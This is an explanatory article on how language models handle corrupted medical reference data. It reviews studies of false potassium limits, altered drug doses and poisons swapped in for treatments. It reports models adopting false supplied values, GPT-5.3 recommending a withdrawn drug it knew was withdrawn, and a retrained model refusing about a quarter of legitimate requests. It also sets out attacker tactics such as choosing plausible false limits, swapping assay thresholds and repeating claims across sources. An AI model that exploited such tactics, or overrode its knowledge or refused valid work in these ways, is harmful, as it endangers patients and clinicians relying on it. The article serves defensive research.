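Some researchers want to replace the shared reference interval with an individual one. Many people's results stay close to their own usual level, so a man whose red blood cell count is always near the top of the range could lose a lot of blood and still have a count within the shared interval.

In *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) studied nearly two billion measurements of 30 common tests. For each test, they divided the typical variation within one person by the variation between people. A ratio below 0.6 means results are highly individual. Red blood cell measures had ratios of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, while potassium, sodium, glucose and calcium had ratios of about 0.7 to 1.2. Potassium therefore varies almost as much within one person as across the population, so a personal interval adds less for potassium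 than for red blood cell measures.

Intervals based only on the patient's own history flagged too many results as abnormal. They flagged 47% of results among outpatients in Israel and 68% in American intensive care units, compared with 30% and 50% for the ordinary interval. Shah and colleagues' own model, NORMA, predicts a patient's next result from the earlier ones, on the assumption that the patient is healthy by population standards, and uses the middle 95% of that prediction as the interval. It flagged 39% of results among the outpatients and 56% in intensive care.

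Among outpatients who were normal by the ordinary interval, 30% of those NORMA flagged died during follow-up, compared with 24% of those flagged by purely personal intervals. But NORMA was no better than the ordinary interval at ranking patients by their overall risk of death.

Individual intervals would make some corruption harder to recognise. No textbook contains the right potassium interval for a particular patient, so a model can't check the interval against what it has learned. Someone would have to recalculate it from the patient's past results to verify it. NORMA also uses the population range to define health, so a falsified population range might distort the individual intervals.

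A patient's history is a useful check on a reference limit shared across patients. If a patient's potassium has stayed between 4.0 and 4.6 for ten years, a result of 6.4 is alarming whatever upper limit the database gives.

### The argument for always trusting the source

One simple policy is for the model to use whatever value it looks up, however odd it looks. This policy is justified if four premises are all true: correct values vary by time and place; the model's learned knowledge is fixed at training and mixes many places and years; the outside source holds the value that applies here and now; and when the two disagree, the model has no better way to decide than to use the source's value.

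A model's medical knowledge goes out of date. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between versions of a guideline. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and an outdated one 15% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines are more widely cited and so leave a stronger trace in the training text. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found outdated medical answers in all eight models it tested.

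Learned figures can also be imprecise. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, repeatedly asked three OpenAI models for reference intervals and analysed 246,842 answers about 47 tests. For a typical test, the standard deviation of the repeated answers was about 16% of the average for the upper limit and 27% for the lower. Answers varied most for tests without good international standards. These models are now old, and the newest, GPT-4o, was already far more consistent than GPT-3.5, so current models probably do much better. But even a model with perfect recall of published ranges could not determine which limit a particular hospital uses unless the hospital had published it.

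Always deferring to a reference source relies on the weak assumption that the source holds the right value. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend retrieval from a controlled store of validated local intervals, but they add that its quality depends on the accuracy and versions of the documents in it. A source can be right in 999 cases out of 1,000 and still be wrong in most of the cases where it differs wildly from what the model has learned. Nearly all the correct entries are close to what the model already knows, so false entries make up a much larger share of the extreme disagreements than of the source as a whole.

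A model can also give a wrong answer when its source is correct. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98% of 1,709 cases but fully applied it in only 78%. Its answers were clinically correct 92% of the time, so many of the lapses were presumably minor.

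### The argument for trusting learned knowledge

The opposite policy is to prefer learned knowledge whenever it conflicts with the reference data. An attacker can change a database entry but cannot rewrite the thousands of textbooks, papers and web pages in a model's training text. If nearly all of these put the upper potassium limit close to 5, a single entry of 6.5 is probably wrong.

This works well for potassium because human physiology has not changed, but it works badly for facts that have, such as the status of a withdrawn drug. For *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the drug that best fits the patient's condition is one that regulators have since banned, withdrawn or given their strongest warning. One is rofecoxib, a painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew in 2004 because of the risk to the heart.

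Five open models, answering without any outside source, chose the problem drug in 77% to 97% of cases. Osama and colleagues also report a broader error rate of 90% to 99%, which seems to count any definite answer, rather than a refusal, as an error.

They then added an audit in which the same model, with different instructions, searched the web for regulatory action against the drug it had proposed. If it found a ban or withdrawal, the model had to choose again, up to three times, or state that no option was safe. The broader error rate fell to between 36% and 41%.

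The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. The baseline instructions required one lettered answer and did not mention refusal, while the audited version explicitly allowed refusal, which may account for some of the improvement. Drugs with the strongest warning also remain legal and are sometimes the right choice.

The date of the training text doesn't explain every failure either. Rofecoxib was withdrawn long before these models were trained, so their training text almost certainly included both the old recommendation and the withdrawal. The same failure occurred in a few trials with newer commercial models that could search the web. In one conversation, GPT-5.3 acknowledged that a drug had been withdrawn and recommended it anyway. These conversations are too few to show how common the failure is, but they show that a model can have the right fact and fail to apply it.

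The audit itself relies on an outside source, so it would pass a withdrawn drug as safe if someone had deleted the record of the withdrawal from that source.

Neither policy is right for every value when the two sources conflict. A better test is how likely the value would be if nobody had tampered with it.

### Calculating the chance of corruption

Bayes' rule answers this by combining two things: how common corruption is, and how often corrupt and intact entries would contain the value in question. If *C* means that the entry is corrupt and *v* is the stored value, then

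P(*C* | *v*) = P(*v* | *C*) P(*C*) ÷ [P(*v* | *C*) P(*C*) + P(*v* | not *C*) P(not *C*)]

Nobody has measured how often attackers corrupt reference data, so these inputs are only illustrative. Suppose 1 entry in 1,000 is corrupt, and a corrupt entry for the upper potassium limit is 6.5 with a 5% chance and 5.3 with a 5% chance. Suppose also that an intact entry has a one-in-a-million chance of being 6.5 and a 10% chance of being 5.3. The 10% is roughly what the survey of laboratories suggests.

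In a million such entries, a thousand would be corrupt, and 50 of those would list 6.5. About one of the 999,000 intact entries would also list 6.5, so 50 of the 51 entries with that value, or 98%, would be corrupt. For 5.3, there would again be 50 corrupt entries but 99,900 intact ones, so only 0.05% would be corrupt. The table also includes 5.7, the highest limit in the survey. If one laboratory in 162 used that limit, its share would be about 0.6%.

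| Stored upper limit (mmol/L) | Probability if intact | Probability if corrupt | Chance that the entry is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| 5.7 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.8% |
| 6.5 | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 98% |

An entry of 5.3 is less likely to be corrupt than the average entry, because intact entries contain that value more often than corrupt ones do. A clever attacker would choose 5.3 for this reason. But even if every attacker did so, only 1,000 of the 100,900 entries with that value would be corrupt, or about 1%.

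The 98% is much less robust. A survey of 162 laboratories cannot show that an honest limit of 6.5 is as rare as one in a million, so that input rests mostly on physiology. The chance of deliberate corruption would fall to about 5% either if honest entries contained 6.5 once in 1,000 times, perhaps because somebody had filed a limit under the wrong patient group, or if only one entry in a million were corrupt. The model should still not rely on the entry, because an accidental one would be just as dangerous to use for an adult.

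A cruder rule would be to doubt every statistical outlier. In a collection of 100,000 entries with 100 corrupt ones, this would flag about 3,100 correct entries if outliers were as common as in the survey. Even if the rule also caught all 100 corrupt entries, only about 3% of the flagged entries would be corrupt. Laboratories have the same problem with other rare errors. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a program that looks for blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. Its estimated share of true alarms ranged from 1% to 75%, depending on how strict the threshold was.

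It is therefore useful to distinguish implausible corruption, where the false value lies outside the range that honest sources use, from plausible corruption, where it lies within that range. A model or a simple program can catch implausible corruption from the value alone. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for telephone conversations with patients that checks their readings in a similar way. Its normal range for systolic blood pressure is 90 to 120 mmHg, but it also has a "plausible range" of 60 to 250 and asks the patient to confirm any reading outside it. A developer could set a plausible range for reference limits too. For the upper potassium limit in adults, a range of 4.5 to 5.7 would catch a corrupted value of 6.5 but miss one of 5.3.

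Catching a corrupted value that looks plausible requires provenance, such as a record of who changed the entry, or a second source for the same laboratory's limit. Suppose the database says 5.3 but the hospital's printed reports say 5.0. Suppose also that every corrupt entry disagrees with the printed report, but only one intact entry in 1,000 does, perhaps because of a delayed update. The disagreement would then raise the chance of corruption from 0.05% to about 33%, which is easily enough to justify calling the laboratory. The second source has to be independent, because two copies of the same corrupted file would agree.

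### How much harm a plausible change can do

An attacker who stays within normal variation can change the potassium limit only slightly. If the attacker raises the upper limit from 5.0 to 5.3, only results above 5.0 and up to 5.3 change from high to normal. A patient with a potassium of 6.4 still gets a warning. A result of 5.2 is rarely an emergency, though it can matter for someone who has kidney disease or has just started a medicine that raises potassium. Had the result been marked high, their doctor might have repeated the test within days and found the level still rising. Most patients would come to no harm, but in a large hospital system a few might miss a repeat test they needed.

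A change of the same size is more serious for a critical value. If somebody raised a laboratory's threshold for urgent calls about potassium from 6.0 to 6.3, the laboratory would not call about a patient at 6.2, and the new threshold might not look strange.

An attacker could more easily hide a false limit for thyroid-stimulating hormone, which rises when the thyroid is underactive. The middle 80% of laboratories in the survey had upper limits from 4.2 to 5.6 mIU/L, so a result of 5.0 could be high or normal depending on the laboratory, even when the limits are genuine. An underactive thyroid usually develops slowly, so doctors have several chances to notice it, but a false limit would also affect how later tests are read.

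Troponin is a more dangerous case. Damaged heart muscle releases this protein into the blood, and doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks. Its decision limits depend on which manufacturer's test, or assay, is used. Commonly used upper limits are 14 ng/L for Roche's high-sensitivity troponin T assay and 26 ng/L for Abbott's troponin I assay, which measures a different form of the protein.

Suppose somebody replaces Roche's limit with Abbott's. A Roche result of 20 ng/L from a patient with chest pain would then appear normal when it is high. The false limit has the right unit and appears in medical literature, so a model could detect the error only by connecting the limit with its manufacturer. Doctors in an emergency department could still discover a heart attack, because they would normally repeat the test within a few hours and do an ECG, but a patient who types the result into a chatbot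 at home has neither safeguard.

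## Why language models accept false values they could recognise

When a model looks up the upper potassium limit and receives a false value of 6.5 mmol/L, the value contradicts what the model learned in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. In most recent experiments, models follow the input, often even when they answer correctly without it.

Early experiments disagreed about how often language models accept a document's answer over their own. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, with a 2023 study, in which they switched to the document's answer about 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped a name in a passage that otherwise still fitted the original person, which revealed the swap. The 2023 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer. A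 reference entry is often just a number and a unit, with no surrounding text to reveal a false limit.

### Why developers want models to follow documents

A model is usually right to follow the reference data it is given, because ranges differ between hospitals and guidelines change. Developers therefore test models for faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied documents whether or not they are true. One such test, FaithEval, has nearly 5,000 questions and, according to *aiXamine* (2025), measures whether a model sticks to the given text even when the text is flawed or contradicts common sense. By that standard, a model that is given a false upper limit of 6.5 for potassium and calls a result of 6.4 normal has answered correctly.

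*HalluLens* (2025) reports that models struggle with these questions and often fall back on common knowledge, which FaithEval counts as a failure. Training a model out of this habit makes it more reliable at using local ranges, but also more likely to repeat false ones. Models get credit on FaithEval for noticing that two documents contradict each other, but not for noticing that a document contradicts what they have learned.

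### Poisons in place of treatments

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how far models take this in medicine. They started with 203 questions that ask whether some outcome is higher, lower or no different with a treatment than with an alternative. Each question comes with reports of the randomised trials that medical experts had used to answer it. GPT-5-mini then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports, and left everything else unchanged. There were four kinds of substitute:

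- invented words, such as "blirbex"
- real treatments for other conditions, such as penicillin
- everyday objects, such as a bowling ball
- poisons and illegal drugs, such as mustard gas and heroin

GPT-5-mini refused to rewrite the reports for three of the poison questions, so the finished dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 items.

Mo and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three Llama models, two versions of OLMo 3, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, which is related to Qwen2.5 and trained for medicine. The models could answer "uncertain" instead of choosing a result. The researchers counted how often the models' answers matched the experts' original answers, which normally requires treating the heroin or the bowling ball as a genuine treatment.

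When the input included the trial reports, the models matched the experts' answers about as often for the substitutes as for the real treatments. They accepted poisons much as they accepted invented words, which they could know nothing about. Another version of the prompt instructed them to be sceptical and to lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence looked implausible. Even with that prompt, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the real treatments. Larger models did no better than small ones, and neither did the medical model. A check of 1,600 sampled answers found no refusals.

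The models' written reasoning occasionally showed doubt. One response included an objection that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment. But another suggested that a SIM card might be a "flat, possibly absorbable" material, and a third began calculating the benefit of a ladder without comment. For poisons, up to 80% of the responses based on trial reports showed no awareness of the problem.

Models chose "uncertain" more often when they saw the question without the reports, so they had some relevant knowledge that the reports suppressed. Even without the reports, they did not always use this knowledge. In one such free-text answer, GPT-5-mini wrote, as if it had seen trial results, that the nerve agent sarin improved patients' health no more than support for self-management did.

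Mo and colleagues also looked inside Qwen2.5-7B to see what happened to its knowledge of an everyday object, the toaster. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers that changes with the surrounding text. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell 50 objects from 50 treatments using these lists, with each term given without context, and it was about 95% accurate. They then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in the altered trial reports.

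At first the numbers still resembled those of an object, but after about six mentions they consistently resembled those of a treatment. The full shift did not occur in a control text made of random sentences from trial reports, with "toaster" replacing some nouns. Mo and colleagues conclude that the model's learned knowledge is briefly active before the evidence overrides it.

This result comes from one word in one small model, and it has a less worrying interpretation. In the altered reports the toaster is the treatment, so a model that processes them correctly should represent it as one. The model may still encode the fact that toasters are kitchen appliances. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) cites earlier research that found both answers represented inside a model whose output gave only one.

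The wording of the questions also matters, because they ask what the supplied studies found. A doctor who thought a trial absurd could still correctly report that it favoured heroin, but would also mention that it was absurd, which the models rarely did.

### Drug doses altered by degrees

Substituting a poison is an extreme change, but a corrupted dose limit may be only slightly wrong. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested smaller changes with 1,294 questions on six subjects, including 249 about drug doses from UpToDate, a reference work that many clinicians use. They asked models each question without a document, then with the correct document, and then with altered versions of it. For the drug questions, they multiplied the correct dose by ten factors from 0.1 to 10.

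The table covers all six subjects. It shows how often each model gave the document's answer when only the model's own answer was right, and when only the document was right.

| Model | Followed the document when it was wrong | Followed the document when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
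| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus used correct documents equally well, but GPT-4o adopted false answers about twice as often. A model can therefore resist false values without losing much of the benefit of true ones.

The models adopted a document's value less often the further it was from the truth. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. It kept that answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched to the document's figure when that was 30 mg, which corrected its mistake, or 45 mg, which led to a more dangerous one.

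Models also followed the document less often when they gave their own answer a higher probability, by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise, depending on the subject. This is sensible only if the probabilities match how often the answers are correct. GPT-4o's were too high for drug doses, averaging 82% when only 58% of its answers were correct.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction. They compared how confident the model was with and without the document, adjusted the two figures to a common scale, and kept the more confident answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, although it also wrongly kept its own answer 8.5% of the time instead of 2%. The models evidently had some of the information needed to reject false values but did not use it.

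### Newer models

These models are now several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the dose experiment on the latest ones. Pham Van and Tran reused ClashEval in 2026, but they used it to compare methods for resolving conflicts on smaller open models.

The closest available evidence comes from Jeripity Venkata's experiment, which used 450 general questions, many about who directed a film or wrote a book. Each question came after a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave it 98% of the time.

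The models could not have answered many of these questions alone, so following the sentence was often reasonable. But a second version reminded the model of its own earlier answer before giving the false sentence. Even when that answer was correct, GPT-5.5 adopted the false one 98% of the time and Claude 93% of the time.

A third version kept the model's first answer in the conversation as its own previous reply. In this version, the models resisted the false answer more often when the fact was well known. Claude adopted the false answer for 95% of obscure subjects and 72% of famous ones, and GPT-5.5's rates were almost identical. If this carries over to medicine, models would be less likely to accept a false potassium limit than a false dose for a rarely used drug.

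Plausibility still matters in newer models. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions along with a passage, but told it to answer from its own knowledge. It gave the answer it had learned 89% of the time when the passage supported that answer, 34% when the passage supported a plausible alternative, and 72% when the alternative was absurd. The plausible alternatives came from real sources and were sometimes defensible, so switching to one went against the instruction but was not always a factual error.

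### Requests that the models had the knowledge to reject

In these experiments the false claim was in a document. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) put it in the user's request instead. The study used 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. An earlier study had found that all five models tested could match such names almost perfectly.

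Chen and colleagues asked language models for a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, so the advice makes no sense. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter all 50 times, and the smaller Llama 3 model did so 47 times. The larger Llama 3 model rejected the most requests, but still only 21 of the 50.

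Chen and colleagues then added a sentence telling the models they could refuse. GPT-4o now rejected 31 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32, but the Llama models' responses barely changed. When the prompt also told the models to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 requests and always gave the correct reason. The smaller Llama model mostly refused without identifying the flaw, so its refusals are weak evidence that it used its knowledge.

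Further training had an even larger effect. Once trained on 300 examples of illogical requests with good replies, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 requests in a new set about cancer drugs, up from 12. But it complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, some of them based on real drug recalls, and the retrained Llama model complied with only 12. The sample is small, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious drawback in a hospital. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a successful balance.

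### Telling the explanations apart

A model may accept a false value for at least four reasons: it recalls the true figure poorly, it treats any text it receives as reliable, it defers to the user, or nobody has told it that it may disagree.

Poor recall partly explains why models accept false doses. Without a document, the models in ClashEval answered between 21% and 58% of the dose questions correctly. A model that cannot recall the maximum dose has little basis for rejecting the one it reads. But poor recall cannot explain the results for drug names or mustard gas, or those in the first column of the ClashEval table, which includes only questions that the model had answered correctly without a document.

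Sycophancy, or deference to the user, fits the case of the letters about brand-name drugs. It fits a drug lookup less well because the user has usually expressed no opinion about the limit. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found that models also credit bad evidence when no user is pressing for it. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure. In one scenario, a source reported a margin of error at least 50 times too small for its sample.

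Opus 4.5 identified that flaw every time it reviewed the claim alone. When it had to combine the four sources, it questioned the figure in its written reasoning in only 15% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those it endorsed the source anyway. Across all scenarios, impossible statistics influenced its estimates almost as much as valid ones. This looks more like trust in professional-looking text than a tendency to please.

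Pham Van and Tran provide further evidence that supplied text suppresses models' own knowledge. They gave models small sets of linked facts, some of them false, along with questions that the models could answer correctly without them. With false facts in the input, Qwen3.5-35B answered only 8% of these questions correctly and Llama 3.1 only 12%, although the instructions allowed them to use their own knowledge. When the models first wrote notes on what they knew about each supplied fact, the figures rose to 67% and 32%. In a similar test, Mo and colleagues asked two small models to answer from memory before showing them the altered trials, and saw only a slight improvement.

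The effect of instructions is large but harder to interpret. In another of Jeripity Venkata's tests, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge instead. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer only 6% of the time and Claude 8%, compared with 100% for both when the prompt told them to use only the document. Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. The newest commercial models can therefore reject a false document when told to. But this instruction does much more than permit disagreement, and a model that obeyed it would also ignore a hospital's correct local range.

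Permitting a model to express doubt does not ensure that it will. The models in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* could always answer "uncertain" in the multiple-choice version, but they seldom did so for absurd treatments. The definition of that option mentioned weak or missing evidence, not impossible evidence, so the models may not have treated it as permission to reject a trial.

A direct experiment could take one false limit, such as 6.5 for potassium, and change one condition at a time:

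| Explanation | Change that should reduce acceptance most |
|---|---|
| Poor recall | Use only limits that the model gives correctly on every attempt |
| Trust in supplied text | Have the model state its own figure before the lookup |
| Deference to the user | Have the user say that they doubt the limit |
| No permission to disagree | Say in the prompt that the model may question the source |

Several explanations may hold at once, so the experiment should also combine the changes. It should include true but unusual limits too. If a model rejects 5.3 as often as 6.5, it has started rejecting more values without getting better at telling true ones from false ones. Pradhan and Goley found this problem with warning prompts, which also reduced trust in valid statistics.

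### What a careful reader would do

A careful reader would not treat every source the same way. Pham Van and Tran express this mathematically. Let π be the share of a source's answers that are right, and score each reply +1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if the model declines to answer. A model that handles conflicts by a fixed rule, such as always following the source, has an average score of

S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)

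where S(1) is its score when the source is right and S(0) its score when the source is wrong. For a model that always follows the source, this is 2π − 1. The rule works very well for an excellent database and badly for an unreliable website. Pham Van and Tran prove that a reader who knows π can always do at least as well as any fixed rule, and does better wherever that rule is not already the best choice.

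Suppose that 999 of 1,000 entries in a drug database are right, and that a model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and scores zero when it declines to answer. A model that always follows the database scores 998. One that follows the true entries and declines to use the false one scores 999. This difference would hardly show up in an ordinary accuracy test, which may help explain why models still accept entries without checking them.

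The difference is much larger if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. If a wrong answer loses 100 points instead of one, the totals are 899 and 999. In general, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1 and about 99% when *c* is 100.

By this standard, some of the answers ClashEval counts as failures are reasonable. A clinician with only a vague memory of olanzapine dosing might well accept 45 mg from a trusted reference work. Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more errors than a real source would contain, without telling the models. Accepting a potassium limit of 6.5 is harder to defend, because the Bayesian calculation showed that such a value is probably false even in a very reliable database.

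The size of a disagreement alone does not show which side is wrong. Pham Van and Tran found that a false document shifted Llama's predictions by almost the same amount whether the model's own answer was right or wrong. A reader also needs to know something about each source, such as the range of limits that real laboratories use.

Models take some account of where a claim comes from. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference, even though repetition adds no evidence. An attacker could exploit this by placing the same false limit in several documents.

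The order of documents can also change the answer. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open models biomedical questions, each with one correct and one contradictory document. Reversing their order changed 11% to 25% of the answers, depending on the model.

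## How such attacks are tested and what the tests have found

In most tests of corrupted data, researchers ask a model a set of medical questions, ask them again with false text in the input, and compare the two sets of answers. The same comparison can produce very different headline figures, depending on which answers the researchers count and what they divide by.

Clean accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly without the false text, and accuracy under corruption is the share it answers correctly when the false text is present. A regression is a right answer that turns wrong once the false text is added. The attack success rate is the share of cases where the corruption causes a wrong answer. The targeted success rate is the share where the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted.

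Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, gets 80 right, and then answers them again with a false passage beside each one. The invented results are:

| Answer with the false passage | Right before (80) | Wrong before (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 44 | 4 | 48 |
| The attacker's wrong answer | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Another wrong answer | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Researchers could summarise this attack in at least six ways:

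| What they count | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers, out of all cases | 52 ÷ 100 | 52% |
| Regressions, out of the answers that were right before | 36 ÷ 80 | 45% |
| The attacker's answer, out of all cases | 42 ÷ 100 | 42% |
| Regressions to the attacker's answer, out of the answers that were right before | 30 ÷ 80 | 38% |
| Regressions, out of all cases | 36 ÷ 100 | 36% |
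| Fall in accuracy | 80 − 48 | 32 points |

The 52% is the most alarming figure, but it includes 16 questions the model got wrong both times. The fall in accuracy is the mildest figure because four improved answers partly offset the 36 that got worse. The 45% is the most useful for judging whether false text overrides a model's knowledge, since it leaves out questions the model could not answer in the first place.

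Even the 45% figure needs a control, because models sometimes change their answers for no evident reason. A careful tester therefore runs the clean questions twice. If four of the 80 right answers turned wrong on the second clean run, the false passages would account for only about 32 of the 36 regressions.

### One false sentence beside an exam question

The largest of these tests, *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), has 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions from five existing collections of exam and patient-care questions. For every wrong option, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a sentence of false medical information supporting it, for a total of 48,889 sentences. In the main test, a model received each question with one of these sentences.

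The study tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11 configurations. The attack lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, was 51.5%. The targeted rate was 45.4%, so in most of these cases the model switched to the answer that the false sentence supported.

For models tested at two levels of reasoning effort, the table shows results for the higher one. The last column covers only false thresholds, the type of claim closest to a false reference range.

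| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a false sentence | Attack success rate | Attack success rate, false thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% | 29.9% | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 53.0% | 36.1% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.6% | 37.2% | 54.0% | 64.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.4% | 68.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 65.1% | 69.3% |
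| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 70.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best clean accuracy, but attacks turned its correct answers into wrong ones about as often as they did for the two weakest models. MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, did no better. More reasoning effort slightly reduced the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it raised the rate from 37.5% to 54.0%, even though it also improved clean accuracy.

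The most effective false claims had the form of rules. Invented exceptions, such as a nonexistent contraindication, succeeded 64.1% of the time on average, and false thresholds 60.9%. Irrelevant details meant to distract the model succeeded only 20.9% of the time.

The threshold result is based on 1,342 questions, but it does not estimate the effect of a false entry in a laboratory table. A typical threshold claim is a full sentence that states a rule, for example that a hospital procedure requires a certain treatment below a certain oxygen level. The sentence gives the model the conclusion as well as the number, whereas the model must draw its own conclusion from a reference range. One of the three threshold claims that Zhou and colleagues print as examples contains no number.

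In a second version of the test, the added text contained one sentence for every option, including a true one for the right answer. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any added text, but this average hides the damage done by the false sentences. Models changed 18.7% of their right answers to wrong ones. These regressions lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average, while gains on questions where the true sentence helped raised it by about 11. The regression rate was 4.2% for GPT-5.4 and 52.0% for MedGemma.

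A panel of 14 clinicians, medical students and clinical researchers checked a sample of 89 questions. They rated the false sentence as clearly false in 73% of them, and for 16% they were not satisfied that the original answer was still the best. Some of the regressions may therefore have been reasonable. The results changed little when GPT-5.4 wrote the false sentences instead of Gemini.

The panel also judged that 34 of 89 replies (38%) were wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. At least 84% of the replies they reviewed were wrong, a much higher share than the same three models produced overall. The sample evidently over-represented failures, so the rate of such harmful replies across the whole benchmark is probably lower than 38%.

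Access to other evidence helped the models keep their right answers in a small test with the hardest questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could search the web, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 82% to 16%, but each figure is based on only about 30 questions. Flash-Lite's share fell less, from 78% to 41%.

### Claims that sound official

Zhou and colleagues presented the false claims as plain statements, as something the patient believed, or as coming from an official source such as a guideline or hospital procedure. Claims attributed to official sources succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.2% for plain statements and 18.5% for patients' beliefs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the widest gap, with 94.1% for official sources and 13.9% for patients' beliefs.

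At their higher reasoning effort, plain statements misled GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than official ones did. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 55.1% for plain statements and 47.1% for official ones. This matters for reference data because a database entry is usually a plain statement of a number and a unit, with no supporting argument.

In February 2026, Omar and colleagues published a separate study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that supports the same conclusion. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing health misinformation. Some were real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation. Others came from social media, and the rest from 300 invented cases that doctors had checked. The researchers recorded whether a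 model accepted the false claim and whether it noticed the faulty argument.

The models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The researchers posed each prompt once in neutral wording and ten times with a logical fallacy, using a different fallacy each time. According to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, most fallacies made the models less likely to accept the claim, but appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made them more likely to. Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions.

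The comparison between notes and posts does not isolate the effect of the source. A health myth on social media may be well known, so a model could reject it because its training text contained many corrections, while a false recommendation in a discharge note is new. Zhou and colleagues kept the questions and types of claim the same but varied the apparent source. Gemini 3.1 Pro still accepted 88% of claims attributed to official sources, compared with 16% of those attributed to patients, which is better evidence that presentation affects acceptance.

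A discharge note is also part of the patient's record, not reference data. But its false recommendation resembles a corrupted guideline in that both appear to come from a professional whom there is no obvious reason to doubt.

### False passages and false reasoning

Retrieval normally supplies a passage rather than a single sentence. Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, used the model Kimi K2.5 to write 2,641 false passages of medical evidence and 1,804 false chains of reasoning, each designed to support a wrong answer to an exam question. The passages were of four types: outdated guidelines, evidence for a similar-looking disease, reversed contraindications, and selective support for a wrong option. The team kept the texts that at least two of three automatic judges rated as wrong in a way that was hard to notice.

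False passages cut accuracy from 85.7% to 33.3%, and false reasoning cut it from 86.2% to 59.1%. These figures are for unnamed models, called "naive consumers", that used the supplied text without any special protection.

For a named model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the damage was smaller but still large:

| Questions and supplied text | Answering directly | Using the text |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, false passage | 86.4% | 54.7% |
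| Harder questions, false passage | 72.9% | 34.1% |
| Exam questions, false reasoning | 88.7% | 60.4% |
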